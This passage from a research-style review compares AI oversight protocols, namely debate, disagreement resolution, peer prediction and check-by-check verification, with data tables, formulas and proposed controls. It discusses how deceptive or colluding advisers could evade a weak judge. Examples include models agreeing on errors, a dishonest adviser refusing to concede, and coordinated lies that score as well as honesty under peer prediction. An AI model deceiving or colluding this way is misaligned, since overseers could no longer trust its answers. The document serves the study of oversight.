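A judged debate with two debaters and three rounds takes six speeches and a verdict. Researchers could instead use that computation to generate several answers from the stronger model, or several verdicts from the judge without a debate, and take a vote. If debate only matches those votes, its advantage over a single unaided verdict may come from the extra computation. Few oversight studies include such a comparison, although Elasky and colleagues tried a second consultant and Arcadia Alignment gave the proposer more time to think.

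The results on discussion don't carry over directly to oversight, however, because the models in these experiments are all trying to answer correctly. If a capable model has learned to give the same false answer to a certain kind of question, nine samples from it will produce a unanimous vote for that answer. Nine verdicts from a weak judge may not help either, if the judge finds the false answer convincing each time. An opponent rewarded for exposing the error has a reason to dispute the answer, but none of these studies tested whether a weaker judge would believe the opponent.

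Voting also needs answers that a program can count. Choi and colleagues could not apply a vote directly to news summaries because no two summaries are the same, and an overseer would have the same problem with research plans or policy reports. On questions with short answers, debate should be expected to beat a vote. To test oversight as well, an experiment would have to include questions on which the stronger model is deliberately and consistently wrong.

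## Do methods that seek agreement do better than debate?

In one 2026 study, weak judges found the truth more often when two models tried to settle their disagreement than when the models debated it. But the judges accepted almost everything the models agreed on, so the result depends more on the models' accuracy than on the judges' oversight. Two other alternatives, peer prediction and a protocol built from small checks, come from studies that didn't compare them with debate.

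### Settling the dispute before the judge rules

Jiang and colleagues call their protocol disagreement resolution. They took the idea from mediation, in which a third party helps two sides settle a dispute instead of ruling on it.

1. Two models, the advisers, answer a multiple-choice question separately. The protocol continues only if their answers differ.
2. Each reads the other's answer and reasoning, lists every point of conflict, and says whose argument is stronger on each. The disputed premise or step behind the disagreement is the "crux".
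3. Each either keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and states its confidence.
4. They stop when they agree, or after five rounds.
5. The judge reads their final positions, knows whether they agree, and may overrule them.

One question was to find an intermediate result in making 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly answered 3/7, since (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o answered 6, but its calculation, 3 × 7 + 3, leaves out a 7 and never produces a 6. In the first round each model adopted the other's answer, and Claude called its own correct solution "overly complex". In the second round both switched back. In the third, Claude identified the missing 7 and kept its answer, GPT-4o changed to 3/7, and the judge approved. The crux was whether a solution must use all four numbers. If GPT-4o had kept its answer in the first round, both models would have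 agreed on the wrong answer and the exchange would have ended.

The study used 620 questions from three sets of expert-level questions: GPQA (graduate science), SuperGPQA (285 graduate subjects) and Humanity's Last Exam. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over two weak judges, GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B. In double consultancy, the judge read a separate case from each adviser.

| Advisers and questions | Stronger adviser | Judge alone | Double consultancy | Debate | Disagreement resolution |
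|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, GPQA | 60 | 25 | 57 | 57 | 67 |
| Same pair, SuperGPQA | 69 | 16 | 64 | 60 | 65 |
| Same pair, Humanity's Last Exam | 64 | 16 | 57 | 40 | 38 |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, GPQA | 65 | 23 | 56 | 58 | 76 |
| Same pair, SuperGPQA | 68 | 18 | 55 | 44 | 66 |
| Same pair, Humanity's Last Exam | 61 | 19 | 53 | 37 | 61 |
| Average | 64.6 | 19.6 | 57.0 | 49.2 | 62.1 |

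Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of advisers, questions and judge, and the gain was statistically significant in 8. Its lead over double consultancy was smaller and less consistent. With GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 it led by 13 points, but with GPT-4o and Claude it trailed by about 3.

### The agreement trap

An exchange can end with the advisers agreeing on the truth, agreeing on an error, or still disagreeing. Jiang and colleagues call agreement on an error the "agreement trap". If the judge accepts whatever the advisers agree on, its accuracy is roughly

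*T* + *D* × *q*

where *T* is the share of questions on which they agree on the truth, *D* is the share on which they still disagree, and *q* is the chance that the judge picks the right side of a dispute. Debaters with fixed answers never agree, so *T* is 0, *D* is 1, and the judge's accuracy is just *q*.

Seeking agreement therefore helps when the agreed answers are right more often than the judge would be after a debate. This assumes that the remaining disputes are no harder to judge than the other questions. The table shows three invented cases of 100 questions each.

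| Case | Agree on truth | Agree on error | Still disagree | *q* | Right after seeking agreement | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak judge, sound advisers | 60 | 30 | 10 | 50% | 65 | 50 |
| Better judge, same advisers | 60 | 30 | 10 | 80% | 68 | 80 |
| Weak judge, misled advisers | 36 | 60 | 4 | 50% | 38 | 50 |

In the first two cases two-thirds of the agreements are right, which is better than the weak judge could do and worse than the good judge could. The same reversal appears in the real results. When the researchers added GPT-4 as a judge and ranked the judges by unaided accuracy, disagreement resolution was 6.3 points ahead of debate with the weakest judges and 3.7 and 2.8 points behind it with the stronger ones. The third case resembles the results with GPT-4o and Claude on Humanity's Last Exam, where the judges were right only 38% of the time.

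The study also includes a proof that seeking agreement does at least as well as debate if the judge is weak enough and the advisers' confidence is accurate enough. The proof guarantees agreement on the truth with probability at least 1 − 8β, where β is the worse of the two advisers' Brier scores at the end of the exchange. β has to be below about 0.06 for the guaranteed probability to reach 50%. Averaged over all their moves, the four advisers scored between 0.24 and 0.27, about what a model would get by always saying 50%. The theorem therefore can't explain the experimental gains.

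### Did anyone oversee the advisers?

With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the advisers agreed in 607 of 619 completed cases. The judge could overrule them but did so only twice. The published accuracies imply that the agreed answer was wrong more than 200 times.

A developer could therefore drop the judge and lose almost nothing. The remaining structured discussion between two models, like other discussions, needs to be compared with simpler ways of using the same models. Always following the stronger adviser would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than the full protocol. For GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2, the protocol beat the stronger adviser by 67.6% to 64.9%, but the whole gain came from GPQA.

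The best evidence for disagreement resolution comes from a second test, in which the researchers dropped questions at random until each adviser was right about half the time. Following either adviser would then score about 50%. Averaged over all 12 combinations, disagreement resolution scored 58.8% and debate 42.4%. The advisers therefore recognised the better argument somewhat more often than chance, though not on Humanity's Last Exam, where accuracy ranged from 34% to 52%.

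This result shows how well the advisers correct each other. As an oversight method, though, the protocol comes close to OpenTrust, the hypothetical method in which the judge always believes the model. The protocol's accuracy depends on the advisers, and the judge would provide little protection if they stopped being reliable.

### How fair was the comparison?

The researchers needed the answer key to select questions on which exactly one adviser was right. An overseer without a key will also face questions that both advisers get wrong. If the advisers give the same wrong answer, they have no disagreement to resolve. If they give different wrong answers, neither can move to the right one, because each may only keep its answer or adopt the other's. Debate between two fixed answers has the same limits. A critic that assesses the proposer's answer could still object to it, unless the critic shares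 the proposer's misconception.

Jiang and colleagues also assume that the advisers follow instructions and reason reliably. They consider debate and disagreement resolution similarly vulnerable to a dishonest model, but disagreement resolution, their own protocol, seems more vulnerable. GPT-4o switched answers in 86% of its moves, so a dishonest partner might win just by refusing to change. In a debate, the dishonest model's opponent keeps objecting until the end, so the judge at least reads the objections.

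In two smaller tests, the researchers either told one adviser to flatter its partner or resist agreement, or had it submit the most persuasive of up to four arguments. Accuracy on GPQA stayed between 67% and 71%, which is somewhat reassuring, but no adviser had to defend an answer it knew to be wrong.

Unlike the advisers, each debater also had to defend its first answer for five rounds, even if the opponent had shown it to be wrong. In the 2018 proposal, by contrast, debaters choose their answers and may resign. The study changed both the models' aim and their freedom to change sides, and either could explain the improvement. The judge's material also differed, with ten speeches of up to 150 words after a debate and two short lists of reasoning steps after disagreement resolution.

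### Cooperating without having to agree

In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested cooperation separately from agreement. They used six pairs of models on the task of deciding whether a model's response contained a mistake. In a competitive version, the debaters argued for opposite verdicts. In a consensus version, they tried to agree. In a collaborative version, they added missing evidence, conceded good points and looked for weaknesses in their own claims, while a program checked their quotations. The collaborative debaters could still disagree, and a judge decided.

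Only the collaborative version did better on average than the stronger model of each pair working alone. It also beat votes that used the same number of tokens. The consensus version scored close to the average of the two models, because the stronger one often gave up a correct verdict. The competitive version scored 14 to 45 points below the stronger model in four of the six pairs. These results are evidence against making agreement the goal, since a judge can learn from a disagreement only if the models state it.

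The score in this study, F2, gives missed mistakes more weight than false alarms. If half of the responses contain mistakes, a judge that flags every response scores 0.83 out of 1. Competition mainly reduced the share of mistakes that the judge caught, so a measure that weighted the two errors equally might show a smaller loss.

Chen and colleagues also prove that collaboration is the best of the three versions and competition the worst, but the comparison is uneven because they use the best equilibrium for each of the two cooperative versions and the worst one for competition, in which the debaters' messages give the judge no information. They also define collaborative debaters as models whose goal is to inform the judge. An overseer can't assume that models have this goal, because the training is meant to produce it.

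### What happens if training rewards agreement?

Jiang and colleagues used their protocol only on models that were already trained. The judge in their study approved more than 99% of the answers the two advisers agreed on. If a developer used the protocol for training and rewarded both advisers for each approved answer, the easiest way to earn the reward would be to agree quickly, whatever the answer. Irving and colleagues rejected a shared reward in 2018 for a similar reason.

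The closest evidence comes from training a single model to agree with itself. The model answers a problem many times, and each answer that matches the most common one earns a reward. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that such training drives the model towards whichever answer was already its most likely. A model that starts out giving a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% ends up giving the wrong answer every time.

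*From the Inside Out* (2026) reports something similar in practice. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained on competition maths problems with voted labels, its answers converged much faster than in training on the known answers, but its accuracy didn't rise to match.

Training on a model's own outputs can still work. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that Qwen models, which had already learned a lot of maths and science, improved when trained this way, while Llama models largely failed to. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) seeks an explanation in whether the errors across a batch of problems are related. Errors can partly cancel out if they are scattered, but not if they all push the same way. This is discouraging for oversight, because two models with the same misconception, or the same reason to deceive, would make errors that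 don't cancel.

### Scoring answers by how well they predict others

Peer prediction also works without known answers, but it doesn't ask models to agree. Economists developed it to encourage honest reports when nobody can check them. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. One model's answer (the source) earns a score for helping a separate model, the expert, predict another model's answer (the target):

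score = log *p*(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log *p*(target's answer)

If the expert first gives the target's answer a 20% probability, then 40% after reading the source's answer, the source scores log 2, or about 0.69. If the probability instead falls to 10%, the source scores about -0.69. The expert can be far weaker than the models it scores, because it only has to predict their answers.

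An example with yes-or-no questions shows why honesty should score higher. If both answers are equally likely and each model's private opinion is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, two honest models agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). After reading an honest source's answer, a well-informed expert therefore raises its estimate of the probability that the target will give the same answer from 50% to 68%. The source scores 0.31 when the two answers match and −0.45 when they don't, averaging about +0.07. A source that always reverses its opinion averages −0.21.

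But if every model reverses its opinion, the opinions match as often as before, and each model again averages +0.07. This is consistent with the main theorem, under which honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives a higher score. A coordinated lie can therefore score just as high.

The theorem also requires every model, including the expert, to assign the same probability to each combination of answers. Models trained on different data won't meet this condition. A second theorem relaxes it for large and varied groups, but with four possible answers and fairly mild values for the theorem's other constants, it requires about 720 participants and as many experts. The training experiment used four participants and one expert.

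In that experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer high-scoring answers over low-scoring ones, using an expert with only 0.135 billion parameters. The model recovered most of the lost accuracy, and more than it did when an AI judge with 7 billion parameters chose the better answers. However, the same training barely changed the accuracy of an ordinary Llama model, so the method only reversed the effect of the deceptive training.

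Peer prediction got better at separating honest answers from deceptive ones as the participants became larger relative to the expert, even when they were more than 100 times its size. An AI judge, by contrast, did worse than guessing against deceptive models five to 20 times its size. The researchers' explanation for peer prediction's improvement is that a weak expert can't work out the answer itself, so it depends more on the source, and a misleading source does more damage to its predictions.

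The pattern varies, though. In one test, an expert with 7 billion parameters scored the honest copy of a much smaller model higher on 81% of questions. But the scores correlated only weakly with correctness when the expert had 0.5 billion parameters (0.19), and negatively when it had 7 billion (−0.16). For the AI judge with 7 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.24. Peer prediction tracked accuracy well in maths and biology, but hardly at all in the humanities.

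Collusion is the main danger. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least half of the participants were deceptive. Results were better with a much smaller expert, though they were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive. Copies of one model that had all learned to deceive on the same questions would be difficult for the method to handle, as they are for a vote.

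Qiu and colleagues compared peer prediction to an AI judge and to a consistency score. They mentioned debate as another approach to oversight but didn't test it, so their results can't show whether peer prediction or debate works better.

### Accepting one answer check by check

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (September 2026) keeps a single model and gives the human reviewer a stricter rule for accepting its claim. The claim stays fixed while the reviewer asks for details and checks them one at a time. The reviewer rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it once the passed checks provide enough evidence.

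Each pass multiplies the evidence by 1/*b*, where *b* is an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes the check, including through human error. The reviewer accepts the claim when the total reaches 1/δ, so a false claim has at most a δ chance of acceptance, however the model responds. If *b* is about one half, five passes are enough for a 5% limit.

Many claims don't have such strong checks. Suppose a model's claim is that a conference schedule meets 100 requirements, and the reviewer checks one at random each time. If the schedule fails only one requirement, a correct check has a 1% chance of finding the failure. If the reviewer does 90% of checks correctly, the claim must pass 332 checks to be accepted at the 5% limit, which is slower than checking all 100 requirements directly.

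The simulations on GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam used a second model as the reviewer and didn't run these prescribed checks. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted without change 32% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong first answers and 25% of its right ones. Nobody has yet tested the protocol's guarantees with human reviewers, and the study didn't compare the protocol with debate.

### Controls for a fair contest

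A useful experiment would run debate and its rivals on the same questions, including those on which the advisers agree and those that both get wrong. It would also need several controls that the existing comparisons lack:

- Debaters should be free to choose their answers and concede. The objection that Elasky and colleagues raise to assigned answers in consultancy applies to debaters too.
- The judge should choose between the two candidate answers before reading any arguments, as people did in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In the study of disagreement resolution, the unaided judge chose from the full list of options.
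- Each method should have the same budget for computation and for the judge's reading. For human reviewers, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes matching the claims, records, tools and total time, including the time spent choosing questions and finding evidence.
- The baselines should include the stronger adviser's answer, a vote, and the answer the advisers agree on with no judge at all. If removing the judge changes nothing, the method isn't using the judge's oversight.
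- Some advisers should try to deceive. One test should have a single deceptive adviser, and another should have two that support the same falsehood. The results should show separately how often the judge accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones.

As a last control, researchers could train models on each method's reward, as they have already done for debate in mathematics. Disagreement resolution is at greater risk than debate of failing this test, because this judge could not tell two models that have learned to agree on errors from two that agree on the truth.
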